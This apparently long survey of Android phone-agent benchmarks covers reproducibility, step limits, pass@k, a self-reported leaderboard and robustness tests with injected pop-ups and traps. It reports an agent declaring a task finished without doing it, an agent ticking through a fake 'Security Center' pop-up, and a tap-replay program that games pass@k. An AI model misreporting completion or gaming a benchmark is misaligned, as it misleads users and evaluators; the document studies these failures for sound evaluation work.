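Two teams that each published one run of Qwen3-VL-8B could report 51.7% and 56.9% without having done anything differently.

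The spread has two possible sources, the phone and the model. A model can give different replies to the same input because servers process requests in batches, and the grouping affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. The sums can differ in their last digits, which occasionally changes the word the model picks. One changed word can lead to a different tap, which changes the rest of the attempt.

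Two models had the same total in every run, which suggests that the phone contributed little to the variation here. If the outcomes of ten of MAI-UI-8B's tasks had been coin tosses, the chance of four equal totals would have been less than 1%. All six models used the same image, so drift severe enough to explain Qwen3-VL-8B's spread should have affected the other models' totals too.

In AndroidFlux's recovery tests, GUI-Owl-7B resumed 15 tasks from saved snapshots four times and solved 6, 5, 8 and 3 of them. The state left by earlier tasks was identical each time, so the variation must come from the model or from timing. The two can't be fully separated, because a screenshot taken a moment too early can change the model's reply.

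Results differ more between the two set-ups than between repeated runs. AndroidFlux tested 18 models both in Docker and on the other emulator, and for nine of them the gap exceeded six tasks, the widest spread in the repeated runs. MAI-UI-8B solved 15 more tasks than Qwen3-VL-8B on the emulator but three fewer in the main Docker run. The cause is unclear and may lie in the software around the phone as much as in the state of the apps. Repeating a test on one image therefore gives a good estimate of the noise within one laboratory but understates the differences between laboratories.

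### Snapshots, pinned versions and early checks

Loading a snapshot before every attempt removes leftovers from earlier tasks, but someone has to create a correct snapshot first. AndroidFlux rebuilt the phone's state by hand for the 15 attempts that could not be replayed. Snapshots also can't restore anything an app stores on a company's server.

Researchers who write their own apps can control the apps' state directly. *MobileGym* stores the entire state of its simulated apps as structured text, so the harness can restore it exactly or start many copies from the same point. The harness can also compare the state before and after an attempt to find unrequested changes, such as an extra message.

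Pinning app versions, as AndroidWorld does, prevents updates from changing a test halfway through. Sui and colleagues do the same for commercial apps and standardise the accounts. However, each app company's servers still control which offers and recommendations an old version displays. Researchers who accept updates have to keep repairing their checkers, as Im and colleagues point out.

Checking the app's state before the agent's first action takes less work. Favreau and colleagues lengthened the delay in contact set-up from one second to three and added a query that confirms the contacts exist. If one is missing, the harness recreates it, and if that fails, the run counts as an equipment fault and restarts. Because the check happens before the agent acts, its result can't depend on whether the agent succeeds. It catches only anticipated faults, though, and a similar check for OsmAnd's map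 would have been just as easy to add.

### Simulated copies of commercial apps

AppSim-Bench is meant to combine the familiar design of commercial apps with the control that an emulator allows. Feng and colleagues built working copies of 17 apps, including WeChat, Amazon, Uber Eats, Instagram and YouTube, and wrote 557 tasks for them based partly on what 15 volunteers did on their phones. The copies run on Android 13 with made-up data. Before each task, the harness clears the app and restores the task's starting state.

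For each app, developers specified the data, the pages and the routes between them, and supplied screenshots of the original. A coding agent then wrote a first version, which people tested and corrected. The Uber Eats copy took 2 hours 22 minutes and 23 rounds of corrections to its ten pages. If the others took as long, all 17 copies would have taken about 40 hours, though this estimate probably leaves out much of the work of writing tasks and checkers.

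The scoring resembles AndroidWorld's, except that the harness first extracts answers to questions from the agent's free-form replies. Feng and colleagues checked 3,933 of these extractions by hand and found no errors. Some tasks require both a change and an answer.

#### Do the copies resemble the originals?

Seven people looked at matching material from the real and copied apps and had to say which was real, with "undecided" as an option:

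| | Single screenshots | Sequences of screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 510 | 255 |
| Undecided | 46.3% | 35.7% |
| Chose the copy, among those who decided | 19.0% | 15.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the copies are hard to tell from the originals by eye. That is fair for single screenshots, but people who did make a choice were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For sequences, they correctly identified the real app in 139 of 255 judgments (55%).

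The copies' behavior matters more than their appearance. They leave out pages that no task needs, and an agent that tries to open one sees a notice that the page is under development. This could help the agent, since the real app wouldn't give it that hint to turn back. The researchers replayed 654 attempts by three models in six of the apps and found that 28 (4.3%) reached such a notice and still succeeded. They treat 4.3% as the most that the notices could have added to the scores.

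The effect varies by model. It was at most 1.8% of attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5 solved only a third of the whole benchmark, so if it did about as well in these six apps, more than a fifth of its successes there came after it had seen a notice. These figures cover only errors in the agent's favour. A missing page might have offered another valid route to the goal, and an agent that looked for it would lose steps or fail.

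Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their apps also lack live feeds, personal recommendations, slow networks and the long histories of real accounts. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) raises the same objection to simulated apps in general, and its developers test on physical phones with live apps instead.

The most direct evidence would come from running the same agents on the same tasks in a copy of an app and in the original. Comparing AppSim-Bench with AndroidDaily, which uses live apps, is a weak substitute. Gemini 3 Pro, ByteDance's Seed1.8 and UI-TARS-1.5 rank in the same order on both, though they score 9 to 20 points higher on AndroidDaily. But the two benchmarks use different tasks, and three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six.

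#### Scores on AppSim-Bench

Feng and colleagues tested 19 agents, allowing up to 50 steps per task. The table shows six of them and groups the tasks by the number of steps a person needs.

| Agent | All tasks | Up to 5 steps | 6–10 steps | 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.3% | 58.9% | 54.3% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.9% | 56.4% | 52.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.7% | 59.2% | 52.1% | 27.4% |
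| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 43.6% | 31.4% | 14.1% |
| MobileAgent-v3.5 | 31.4% | 41.5% | 26.4% | 15.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22.6% | 30.1% | 22.9% | 6.7% |

The top three agents solved 280, 278 and 277 tasks, but the researchers give only one score per agent. AndroidFlux's repeated runs varied by up to six tasks on a test a fifth of the size, so this ranking means very little. Resetting the apps removes drift but not the models' randomness.

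Every agent failed the same 159 tasks (28.5%). In one of these, the agent must add up the three most expensive items in a long Amazon cart. The answer is 3,118.98, but every total they reported was too low, which suggests that they stopped before reaching the end of the list. Because the cart is the same in every run, the researchers can attribute the error to the agents. In the live Amazon app, a price change or an item going out of stock could explain it equally well.

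#### Larger collections of copies

*OpenMobile-2* (2026) presents 35 copies of commercial apps. Annotators repeatedly compared each copy with the live app and corrected the differences. A program then replayed the app's main functions to confirm that each step changed the stored data as intended. The median copy has 166 possible actions, and the new apps average about 1.5 times as many as the 12 MobileGym apps in the same collection. More actions give an agent more ways to go wrong, as in a real app. But each copy reproduces the app as it was when the annotators compared them, so it becomes outdated, as a pinned version does.

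## Step budgets, retries and the public leaderboard

Even on perfectly reset phones, an agent's score depends on how many actions the testers allow, how many attempts they give the agent and which attempts they count towards the published figure. These choices can change a score by more than the gap between the leading agents.

### The official limit and a generous one

AndroidWorld assigns each task a complexity score and allows an agent ten times that many steps. The text-message task described earlier has a complexity of 1.2, so its limit is 12 steps, which is also the median across the 116 templates. That limit would be tight for the lunch expense task, which takes about ten actions, because one wrong tap and the tap that undoes it would use up the remaining two.

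Zhang scored ScopeAct and ten other agents under two sets of rules. The generous rules allow 100 actions and 30 minutes per task and use the corrected checkers from the section on checker errors. The official rules use AndroidWorld's limit and original checkers. The agents ran only under the generous limits, and Zhang applied the official rules to the recordings afterwards. The table shows seven of the agents, the first five of which use GPT-6.1 Sol as their large model.

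| Agent | Generous rules | Official rules | Average actions per task (generous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeAct | 96.3% | 81.0% | 14.3 |
| Minitap | 92.8% | 77.6% | 14.5 |
| MobileWorld's own agent | 91.4% | 62.9% | 18.6 |
| M3A | 88.8% | 79.3% | 13.5 |
| T3A | 85.3% | 72.1% | 13.3 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 68.1% | 56.0% | 30.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 56.0% | 54.6% | 11.6 |

MobileWorld's agent drops from third to seventh of the eleven. ScopeAct stays first, but under the official rules it leads M3A by only 6 of 348 attempts.

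The two columns differ in both the limit and the checkers. For two agents, we can separate the effects using the published counts. ScopeAct lost 1.7 points because of the checkers and 13.5 because of the limit, which excluded 47 attempts, out of 348 in total, that the original checkers had passed. Minitap lost 3.4 points because of the checkers and 11.8 because of the limit. The checkers can explain at most 3.4 of the 28 points that MobileWorld's agent lost.

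The agents ran without knowing the official limit. If the limit is 12 actions, an agent that saves the expense on its eleventh action and then takes two more to check the entry fails under the official rules, although it might have stopped earlier if it had known. The official column therefore shows what the agents would score if the harness cut them off without warning, and probably understates what they could score under a limit they knew in advance.

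The step limit also affected medium tasks most, removing 31 of ScopeAct's successes on AndroidWorld's medium tasks, 9 on the hard ones and 7 on the easy ones. As a result, ScopeAct scored lower on medium tasks (66.7%) than on hard ones (71.9%). AndroidWorld's difficulty labels are separate from the complexity scores that set the limits, and ScopeAct typically used 75% of its allowed steps on medium tasks but 64% on hard ones.

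The rules also change some conclusions about ScopeAct's design. With the small open model Qwen3.5-9B picking the actions, ScopeAct scores 89.9% under the generous rules and 57.8% under the official ones. On the tasks that both versions solved, the small model took 18.6 actions on average, compared with 12.7 for the usual model. Removing the subgoals and reviews lowered ScopeAct's score by 16 points under the generous rules and about 9 under the official ones.

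*MAPLE* (2026) presents an agent that scored 75.9% within AndroidWorld's step limit and 81.0% with three times as many steps. Its developers argue that some tasks can't be completed within the official limit because the agent has to open records one by one to find hidden details, so longer lists take more taps. The gain was six tasks, and some models' totals varied by as much between identical runs in AndroidFlux.

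A user would rarely mind if an agent took 14 actions instead of 12, so the score under the more generous step budget better measures whether an agent can do a task. But the official score penalises agents that take unnecessary steps, which cost more and take longer. A table that mixes the two scores is misleading.

### Other rules that change the score

Some harnesses never apply the step limit. Minitap runs a whole task inside what AndroidWorld counts as one step, so the official limit has no effect. Favreau and colleagues stopped their first version after 30 minutes and the final one after an hour, and also capped internal steps. They found that 35 of the first version's 193 successful attempts, and 35 of the final version's 341, used more taps, swipes and other device actions than AndroidWorld allows. Counting those attempts as failures would lower the first version's score from 83.2%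 to 68.1% and the final version's from 98.0% to 87.9%.

Those figures aren't directly comparable with Zhang's. He counts each decision as one action, even if the harness turns it into several operations on the phone, whereas Favreau and colleagues count the operations. An agent that fills in a field with one command can look much more efficient under Zhang's method.

The set of tasks can differ too. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025) reports AndroidWorld results on 80 of the 116 tasks. Its agents couldn't answer questions or draw, so the researchers left out tasks that require either. They also checked for success after every step, which would have made some other tasks trivial, so they removed those as well. Most of the omitted tasks were easy, so the remaining set is harder. But checking at every step helps the agent, because it can pass without recognising that it has finished, and it gets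 credit for reaching a correct state even if it would later have undone it.

Teams also score partial success differently. *Surfer 2* (2025) gives it half a point, while Favreau and colleagues count it as a failure. This difference matters less than the step limit because only a few of AndroidWorld's templates combine two tasks.

### One attempt, several attempts and every attempt

The usual score, pass@1, is the success rate when the agent gets one attempt at each task. Researchers who run each task *k* times can also report pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once, and pass^k, the share that it solves every time.

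If an agent solves a task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*

If an agent solves every task 90% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts (pass@3) is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, while its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3) is 0.9³, or 72.9%.

Real agents are more likely to succeed on some tasks than on others, which brings the three figures closer together. An agent that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 90% on all three. Most agents fall between this case and an equal chance on every task. Surfer 2's entry on AndroidWorld's public leaderboard gives 87.1% for a single run and 93.1% for pass@3. If every task had been equally likely to fail, pass@3 would have been 99.8%, so its failures must have been concentrated on tasks it rarely solves.

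The first version of Minitap shows how much room this leaves in reporting. It solved 91 tasks in one run and 102 in the other. It solved 88 of them both times, 17 only once and 11 never. From these two runs, a team could publish any of these figures:

| Figure | Score |
|---|---|
| First run | 78.4% |
| Second run | 87.9% |
| Average of the two (the published score) | 83.2% |
| Solved at least once (pass@2) | 90.5% |
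| Solved both times (pass^2) | 75.9% |

The runs used different seeds, so "solved at least once" means that the agent solved at least one version of the task. Of the 17 tasks with different results, the agent did better on 14 in the second run. If the two runs had been equally hard, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The second seed may have produced easier versions of the tasks, although the single agent that Favreau and colleagues used for comparison solved 51 tasks with each seed.

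#### Why pass@k is a poor fit for phones

Pass@k comes from tests of code writing, where a model can produce several programs and keep the one that works. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, object to using it for phone agents because each attempt changes the state of the apps. If the agent records a lunch under "Housing" on its first attempt and gets it right on the second, the user has two expenses for one lunch. AndroidWorld resets the phone between attempts, so the duplicate never appears in its tests.

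They also object that pass@k can reward a recording. Someone could run an agent *k* times on a task, save the taps from one successful attempt, and replay them without looking at the screen. If the app always starts in the same state and responds in the same way, the replay succeeds whenever at least one of the *k* attempts did. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* for each task, where *p* is the agent's chance of success on a single attempt, so the recording's expected score equals the agent's pass@k.

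The Meta team tested this on three benchmarks:

| | Original model | Replay of its successes |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop computers) | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The replay program takes up about one megabyte. It did better than the model on MobileWorld because it makes the same taps every time, while the model sometimes fails tasks it can solve. According to AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a write-up of a talk by D'Oro, this comparison used Gemini 3 Pro and 96 of the 201 tasks. The harness for DigiWorld, the team's own set of 15 simulated apps, varies the data, appearance and starting screen between attempts, so a recorded tap often lands on the wrong thing.

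AndroidWorld is open to the same trick if the tester always uses one seed, since the names and numbers then stay the same. This is common. For example, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) describes one attempt per template with seed 30 and the official step limit. A fixed seed helps compare methods within a study because every method gets the same goals. But a developer who debugs an agent on seed 30 and then reports its score on seed 30 may have fixed errors that occur only with those names and numbers.

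### How precise a single run is

A run of AndroidWorld has 116 outcomes. If an agent's true success rate is *p* and each task is like a separate coin toss with that probability, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / 116 )

At a score of 80%, the margin of error is 7.3 points in either direction, so a single run could easily give any score from 73% to 87%. If two agents both score about 80% and their results are independent, the margin on the difference between their scores is about 10 points. Running both agents on the same tasks narrows that margin somewhat, but only if the researchers compare the results task by task.

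The coin-toss assumption is wrong in two ways, and the direction of the error depends on what the score is for.

The 7-point margin overstates how much the score would change in another run of the same tasks. Suppose an agent always solves 70% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and solves the other 20% half the time. Its average is 80%, but only the results on those 23 tasks can vary, so the margin is about 4 points. This fits AndroidFlux's repeated runs, in which the totals of even the most variable models varied about half as much as the formula predicts.

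Seven points is probably too little when estimating how the agent would do on similar tasks outside the test, because tasks in the same app tend to fail together. The final version of Minitap failed three tasks in the exercise app OpenTracks, all in the same run. Four apps supply about half of AndroidWorld's tasks, so an agent that handles one of them badly can lose many points at once.

D'Oro and colleagues simulated a larger test to see how often a 95% interval contains the true success rate, which should be 95% of the time. The simulated test had 15 apps with 8 task templates each, 27 versions of each template and 3 attempts at each version, or 9,720 attempts in all. Intervals that accounted only for differences between repeated attempts contained the true rate 17% of the time. Also accounting for differences between versions of a task raised this to 56%, and adding differences between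 templates brought it to about 95%. Repeating the same tasks more often narrows the first kind of interval but doesn't show whether other templates would have been easier.

To fix this, they build the interval from repeated random draws. For each app, they draw a new set of templates from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then draw versions of each template and attempts at each version in the same way. They compute each app's success rate, average the apps with equal weight, and repeat this many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

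The 17% figure doesn't apply directly to most AndroidWorld scores. A single run attempts each template once, so its 7-point margin already includes differences between templates and leaves out only the tendency of tasks in the same app to fail together. The warning is more relevant to a team that runs the same 116 tasks ten times and reports the spread of the ten scores as its uncertainty.

### The AndroidWorld leaderboard

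AndroidWorld's public leaderboard is a shared spreadsheet to which developers submit their scores. It opens with a warning that the results are self-reported and nobody verifies them. In early 2026, 36 of the 40 ranked entries listed a single trial and the other four listed none. The only score for OSCAR, an unranked system, was 61.6% for the best of four attempts.

With single runs, much of the ranking is within the margin of error. Three systems tied at 76.7%, and the next four scored between 70.7% and 75.0%. The highest and lowest of these seven systems differ by seven tasks, so a second run of each could have put them in almost any order.

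Developers can also replace their scores. DroidRun's rose from 63.0% to 78.4% in September 2025 and to 91.4% in October, while Minitap's rose from 74.1% to 91.4% in three updates between September and December. Gains this large must come mostly from real changes to the agents, not luck. But because developers can choose when to submit, lucky runs are also more likely to be reported. If a team ran an unchanged 80% agent five times and submitted the best result, it would report between 82% and 84% on average, depending on how many tasks have outcomes that vary between runs.

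Some entries also come from models trained on the test itself. V-Droid, which scored 59.5%, was trained on data from AndroidWorld's apps and tasks, according to the note beside its entry. The seeds change the names and dates, but a model trained on a template has learned where the buttons are and what the checker requires. Its score is therefore weak evidence of its performance on apps it wasn't trained on.

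Favreau and colleagues report that five systems on the leaderboard had scored 100% by 9 November 2026, each in a single trial. One vendor, Vostride, reports that its agent-qa completed 116 of 116 tasks with its memory and self-improvement functions turned off.

An agent that completes all 116 tasks in one run may still have a true success rate below 100%. The simple margin-of-error formula wrongly gives zero at 100%, but Wilson's method, used in the section on AppAgent, gives a lower end of 116 / (116 + 1.96²), or 96.8%. An agent that solves each task 98% of the time would get all 116 right in about one run in ten, so a team could reach 100% by running it repeatedly. The top systems are now tied on the leaderboard, and a second trial of each would probably separate them.

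### Minitap's scores

Minitap has the best-documented history of any agent on the benchmark because its developers retested it and published the lower result. In February 2026, Favreau and colleagues reported that it had solved all 116 tasks, the first system to do so. In November, they published new runs of what they call the initial system and of a revised one. Zhang's test is the only one here run by someone other than Minitap's developers.

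| Test | Main model | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 91.4% |
| Developers, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 100% |
| Developers, November 2026, initial system | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 83.2% |
| Developers, November 2026, final system | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 98.0% |
| Zhang, original checkers, up to 100 actions | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 89.4% |
| Zhang, original checkers, official limit | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 77.6% |

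Luck can't explain the fall from 100% to 83.2%. Eleven tasks failed in both November runs, including the expense task whose checker rejects an exact copy of the notes. The February system was told to enter text exactly as given, so it should have failed that task too, unless its harness or scoring was different. Other likely causes are the newer phone software, the replacement models and code changes.

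The final system has the same agents and models as the initial one, plus the added rules and tools. Favreau and colleagues developed it over 27 rounds on twelve seeds, then tested it on three held-out seeds. It solved 114, 112 and 115 tasks, or 98.0% on average. Its pass@3 was 100% and its pass^3 was 94.0%. Each of the seven failures was on a different task.

This is much stronger evidence than a single perfect run, because the new seeds rule out an agent that has merely learned particular names and dates. But the templates stayed the same, and the team wrote its rules after seeing failures on them, so the test doesn't show how the agent would do on tasks from other templates. On the 92 tasks that the team classes as fresh instances, the average was almost the same, at 97.5%. The development process was also slightly looser than planned. No version met the team's original criteria for a final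 test, and the team chose which version to test by a narrower procedure that it had declared in advance.

The team allowed up to three attempts when the equipment failed, for example when an emulator crashed, but never when the agent itself failed. This is fair as long as the harness classifies failures without regard to the result. A team that counted its own agent's crashes as equipment failures would be reporting something closer to pass@3 without disclosing it.

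#### Two sets of ablations

Favreau and colleagues also repeated their tests of Minitap with one part removed at a time. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the November results. A minus sign means Minitap did worse without that part.

| Change to Minitap | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No division of labour among agents | −21 | −26.1 (−35.6 to −16.7) |
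| No check on typed text | −15 | −0.6 (−7.2 to +6.7) |
| No loop detection | −9 | No measurable difference |
| Small model as the decision agent | −89 | −68.9 (−77.8 to −60.0) |
| Small models in other roles | −42 to −49, for one role at a time | +0.6 (−6.1 to +7.2), for all at once |

The two largest effects appear both times: dividing the work helps on AndroidWorld, and the decision agent needs a strong model. The other results largely disappeared. February's ablations had no confidence intervals, and the paper's figure for the check on typed text was 7 points in the abstract but 15 in the results.

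The comparison isn't like for like, because three things changed between the tests:

- **Code.** In February, the decision agent looked for loops by reviewing its own history. In November, a separate program did so, and a new final check compared the phone with the request. The November test of typed text also removed less. It took out the program that compares the field with the intended text, but the agent probably still received the field's contents and could notice an error itself.
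- **Models.** Google and Meta models from February were no longer usable. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro, and Llama 3.3 replaced Llama 3.1 in the role that turns decisions into commands. Newer models may need less help from checks.
- **Devices.** February's tasks ran on emulators in the company's own cluster. In November, the full test used cloud emulators with Android 14 for 90 tasks, Pixel 7 phones with Android 17 for 16, and the standard emulator with Android 13 for 10. The ablations covered only the 90 cloud tasks, which left out text messages, Bluetooth and most questions about dates.

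The starting score also differed. A system at 100% can only get worse when a part is removed, so even random failures look like evidence that the part matters. In November, the full system solved 79.4% of the 90 tasks, so a change could raise or lower the score.

The speed and cost claims didn't hold in November either. In February, Minitap took 31 seconds per task and the single agent took 68, but in November Minitap was slower. Using small models in most roles cut the cost per task from $1.58 to $1.07 in February, but in November the mixed version cost $1.32 and the version with a large model in every role cost $1.26.

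Whether dividing the work helps depends on the test. On 92 of the small web tasks in MobileMiniWoB++, the initial system solved 64.1% with the division of labour and 70.7% without it. A typical task took 96 seconds with it and 38 seconds without it. These tasks fit on one screen and need little planning, so a planner mostly adds delay.

### Two models tested by three teams

GUI-Owl-7B and MAI-UI-8B are useful test cases because anyone can download them, and three teams have published scores for each on all 116 tasks.

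| Source | GUI-Owl-7B | MAI-UI-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own score | 66.4% | 70.7% |
| *AndroidFlux*, ordinary emulator | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| AndroidFlux, Docker, average of four runs | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Zhang, generous rules | 56.0% | 68.1% |
| Zhang, official rules | 54.6% | 56.0% |

MAI-UI-8B leads by 12 points in one row and trails by 9 in another, so a reader who saw only one of these sources might be confident but wrong about which model is better.

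The step limit explains the difference between Zhang's two rows. MAI-UI-8B took 30.5 actions per task on average and GUI-Owl-7B took 11.6, so the limit cut off many of MAI-UI's attempts and few of GUI-Owl's. Alibaba had found that a longer step budget in training improved MAI-UI's results, and the longer budget may have taught the model to keep trying. If Alibaba's own test also allowed many steps, that would explain why its 70.7% is so close to Zhang's 68.1%.

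For AndroidFlux's rows, the same team tested the same model on the ordinary emulator and in Docker. The difference between the results could come from the emulator's software, the timing of screenshots or the way the team served the model. The limit doesn't explain it, and neither does chance in the Docker runs, since MAI-UI-8B had the same total in all four.

Sampling error can explain much of the difference between GUI-Owl-7B's reported scores. The developers' 66.4% comes from a single run and has a 95% interval of about 57–74%, which covers both AndroidFlux results and almost reaches Zhang's. Zhang used three seeds, and GUI-Owl's scores varied by several points between them.

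AndroidFlux's full list suggests that set-up explains more of the gap between published and reproduced scores than exaggeration by developers does. Of the 21 systems with published scores that the team ran in Docker, 20 scored lower than their developers reported. The team also ran 14 of the 21 on the ordinary emulator, where 8 scored lower than reported and 6 scored higher. Those 14 averaged 2.4 points below their published scores on the emulator and 8.0 points below in Docker. Most of the Docker shortfall therefore seems to come from the Docker set-up, and a smaller part may reflect developers publishing their better runs.

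Scores listed under the same agent name may also come from different models. The list gives FinalRun, a commercial agent, a published score of 97.4% and a Docker score of 71.6%, the largest gap for any multi-part agent on it. The AndroidFlux team ran its agent frameworks with Gemini Flash 3.0, which solved only 49.1% of the tasks in Docker with a simple prompt. If FinalRun's developers used a stronger model, the 26-point gap is little evidence against their published score. Changing the model can have a large effect: M3A and T3A scored 25.4% and 30.6% with GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, and they score 79.3% and 72.1% with GPT-6.1 Sol under the official rules.

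## Tests with disturbances and use on ordinary phones

AndroidWorld tasks run without disturbances. No messages arrive, no app shows a rating prompt, and the phone carries out every tap. In August 2026, two research teams published versions of AndroidWorld that add disturbances to measure how much agents' scores drop.

### AndroidReality: one disturbance per task

Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, keep AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and its checkers. They add a program between the emulator and the agent that causes one of 24 disturbances in each task. The published percentages imply these numbers of tasks for each kind:

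| What the disturbance changes | Examples | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | Larger or smaller text, dark theme, landscape orientation, a half-loaded page | 44 |
| What follows an action | An advertisement, a permission request, a security pop-up, a message notification | 44 |
| The action itself | A tap that arrives late or not at all, a frozen app, a jump to the home screen | 28 |

Eight open models attempted each disturbed task once, with a budget of 20 times as many steps as a person needs. Six of them are versions of GUI-Owl:

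| Model | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7% | 43.1% | 24.6 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7% | 41.8% | 22.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8% | 48.3% | 15.5 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9% | 37.1% | 19.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7% | 26.3% | 22.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1% | 29.7% | 13.4 |

These drops are much larger than the roughly five-point difference between identical runs in *AndroidFlux*. The ranking also changes, with GUI-Owl-7B moving from third without disturbances to first with them.

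The largest drop in the paper, 36 points for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, probably comes from differences in set-up rather than from the disturbances. Liu and colleagues apparently took the model's undisturbed score, 64.2%, from its developers. When the AndroidFlux team ran the model on ordinary AndroidWorld, it scored between 21.6% and 24.1%, which is lower than the 27.6% it scored in Liu and colleagues' test with disturbances.

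Liu and colleagues conclude that changes to the screen do the most harm. The models specify taps by coordinates, and many keep tapping a button's usual position after it has moved, in extreme cases dozens of times. But the effects differ a lot between models. GUI-Owl-1.5-4B lost 25 points on tasks with a changed screen and 2 on tasks with interruptions, while GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost 14 points with a changed screen and 26 with interruptions.

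The figures for single disturbances are even less reliable. A message notification lowered the average score of the six GUI-Owl models from 73% to 13%, but all their scores are multiples of 20%, so each probably comes from five tasks. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B even scored higher with the dark theme than without it.

Some of the failures would be hard for a user to spot. When GUI-Owl-7B had to save a contact's phone number on a phone set to smaller text, the form had shifted, so the agent typed the number into the "Company" field and saved the contact. In another task, it had opened the quick settings to raise the brightness when a message arrived. It dismissed the notification, ended up on the home screen and reported the task finished without touching the slider.

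### A security pop-up, step by step

In one task, the agent must delete three recipes (Zucchini, Garlic and Soup) from the app Broccoli. When GUI-Owl-7B opens the app, the disturbance program displays a pop-up titled "Verify this action", with buttons to continue or cancel.

The harness sends the model a screenshot as usual, along with the request and the history. Nothing in this message identifies the pop-up as unrelated to the task. The pop-up's title seems to fit, since a phone might ask for confirmation before deleting something, although the agent hasn't tried to delete anything yet. The model chooses to continue.

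The next screenshot shows a "Security Center" with a summary of risks. The model ticks every box on three pages and runs out of steps at a page about the scope of its approval. It never reached the list of recipes, so all three are still in the app's database and the checker fails the attempt.

Liu and colleagues then had the same model check four things before each action: whether it is repeating something that has already failed, whether its last action had the intended effect, whether something unrelated covers the screen, and whether the screen still belongs to the task. If it finds a problem, it gets a few actions to fix only that problem. In the recipe task, the model identified the pop-up as unrelated, tapped "Cancel" and went on to delete the recipes.

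Across the whole benchmark, the self-check cut GUI-Owl-7B's failures from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. Disturbances therefore added 16 failures before the change and 15 after it, so the check improved the agent overall but barely reduced its sensitivity to disturbances. It also adds a model call to every step.

Closing every pop-up would be a bad rule on a real phone. To record a voice memo, for example, an agent must accept the app's request for the microphone.

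### AnTrap: interruptions and simulated mistakes

*Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AnTrap, a benchmark that adds ten types of disturbance to 236 tasks, 116 from AndroidWorld and 120 new ones for the same apps. Some of the disturbances resemble AndroidReality's, such as pop-ups, a blurred part of the screen or a phone that stops responding for several steps.

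Other disturbances imitate the agent's errors. The test harness may move a tap by 20 to 50 pixels, tap "Cancel" when the model chose "Confirm", or show the model a screenshot from three steps earlier. The history still records the action the model chose, so the model can detect the mistake only from the next screenshot.

Each scored attempt contains exactly one trap. The table gives results for six of the 16 models and for people, who faced only the types of trap that make sense for a person.

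| | No trap | Average over all traps | Pop-ups and alerts | Sudden jump to the home screen or recent apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 93.4% | 94.1% | 92.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 66.5% | 64.8% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 63.6% | 61.9% | 61.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B (reasoning version) | 69.5% | 62.4% | 60.2% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 56.6% | 55.1% | 52.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 47.7% | 43.2% | 26.3% |
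| MAI-UI-8B | 53.4% | 48.7% | 40.3% | 44.5% |

People hardly noticed the traps, so the tasks remained possible. Shifted taps had little effect on most models, probably because the next screenshot clearly shows that nothing happened. Losing the current page did more harm, especially to GUI-Owl-7B, which solved fewer than half as many tasks after a single press of the home or recent-apps button.

These scores are pass@3, which understates the damage. If a trap lowered an agent's chance of completing a task from 80% to 50%, its pass@3 would fall only from 99% to 88%. The drops therefore can't be compared with AndroidReality's, which come from single attempts.

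The way Gan and colleagues place the traps may slightly exaggerate the damage. A trap has a 16% chance of occurring at each step, and if an attempt ends before one occurs, the harness starts again. An agent that takes a short route often finishes before a trap occurs, and the harness discards that success. Attempts in which the agent takes unnecessary steps are more likely to count. The harness needed 1.3 attempts on average, so it discarded nearly a quarter of them.

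#### Training with traps

Gan and colleagues also trained GUI-Owl-7B by reinforcement learning, using the same kind of group comparison that Alibaba used for MAI-UI. Ordinary training raised its score by 7 points on undisturbed tasks but by only 2 on tasks with pop-ups. When every training attempt contained a pop-up or alert, the score with pop-ups rose by 11 points, from 43.2% to 54.2%. With a mixture of all ten types of trap in training, the gain was 3 points.

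Training barely helped with jumps to the home screen, even when the agent trained only on these jumps (26.3% to 29.2%). Gan and colleagues suggest that agents rely too much on the current screen and too little on what they did before. An agent can close a pop-up using only the current screen, but it needs the history to find its way back to a half-finished task.

### Are invented disturbances realistic?

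Interruptions in these tests may be more frequent or more severe than those on real phones. For example, few real pop-ups lead to a security wizard with three pages of checkboxes.

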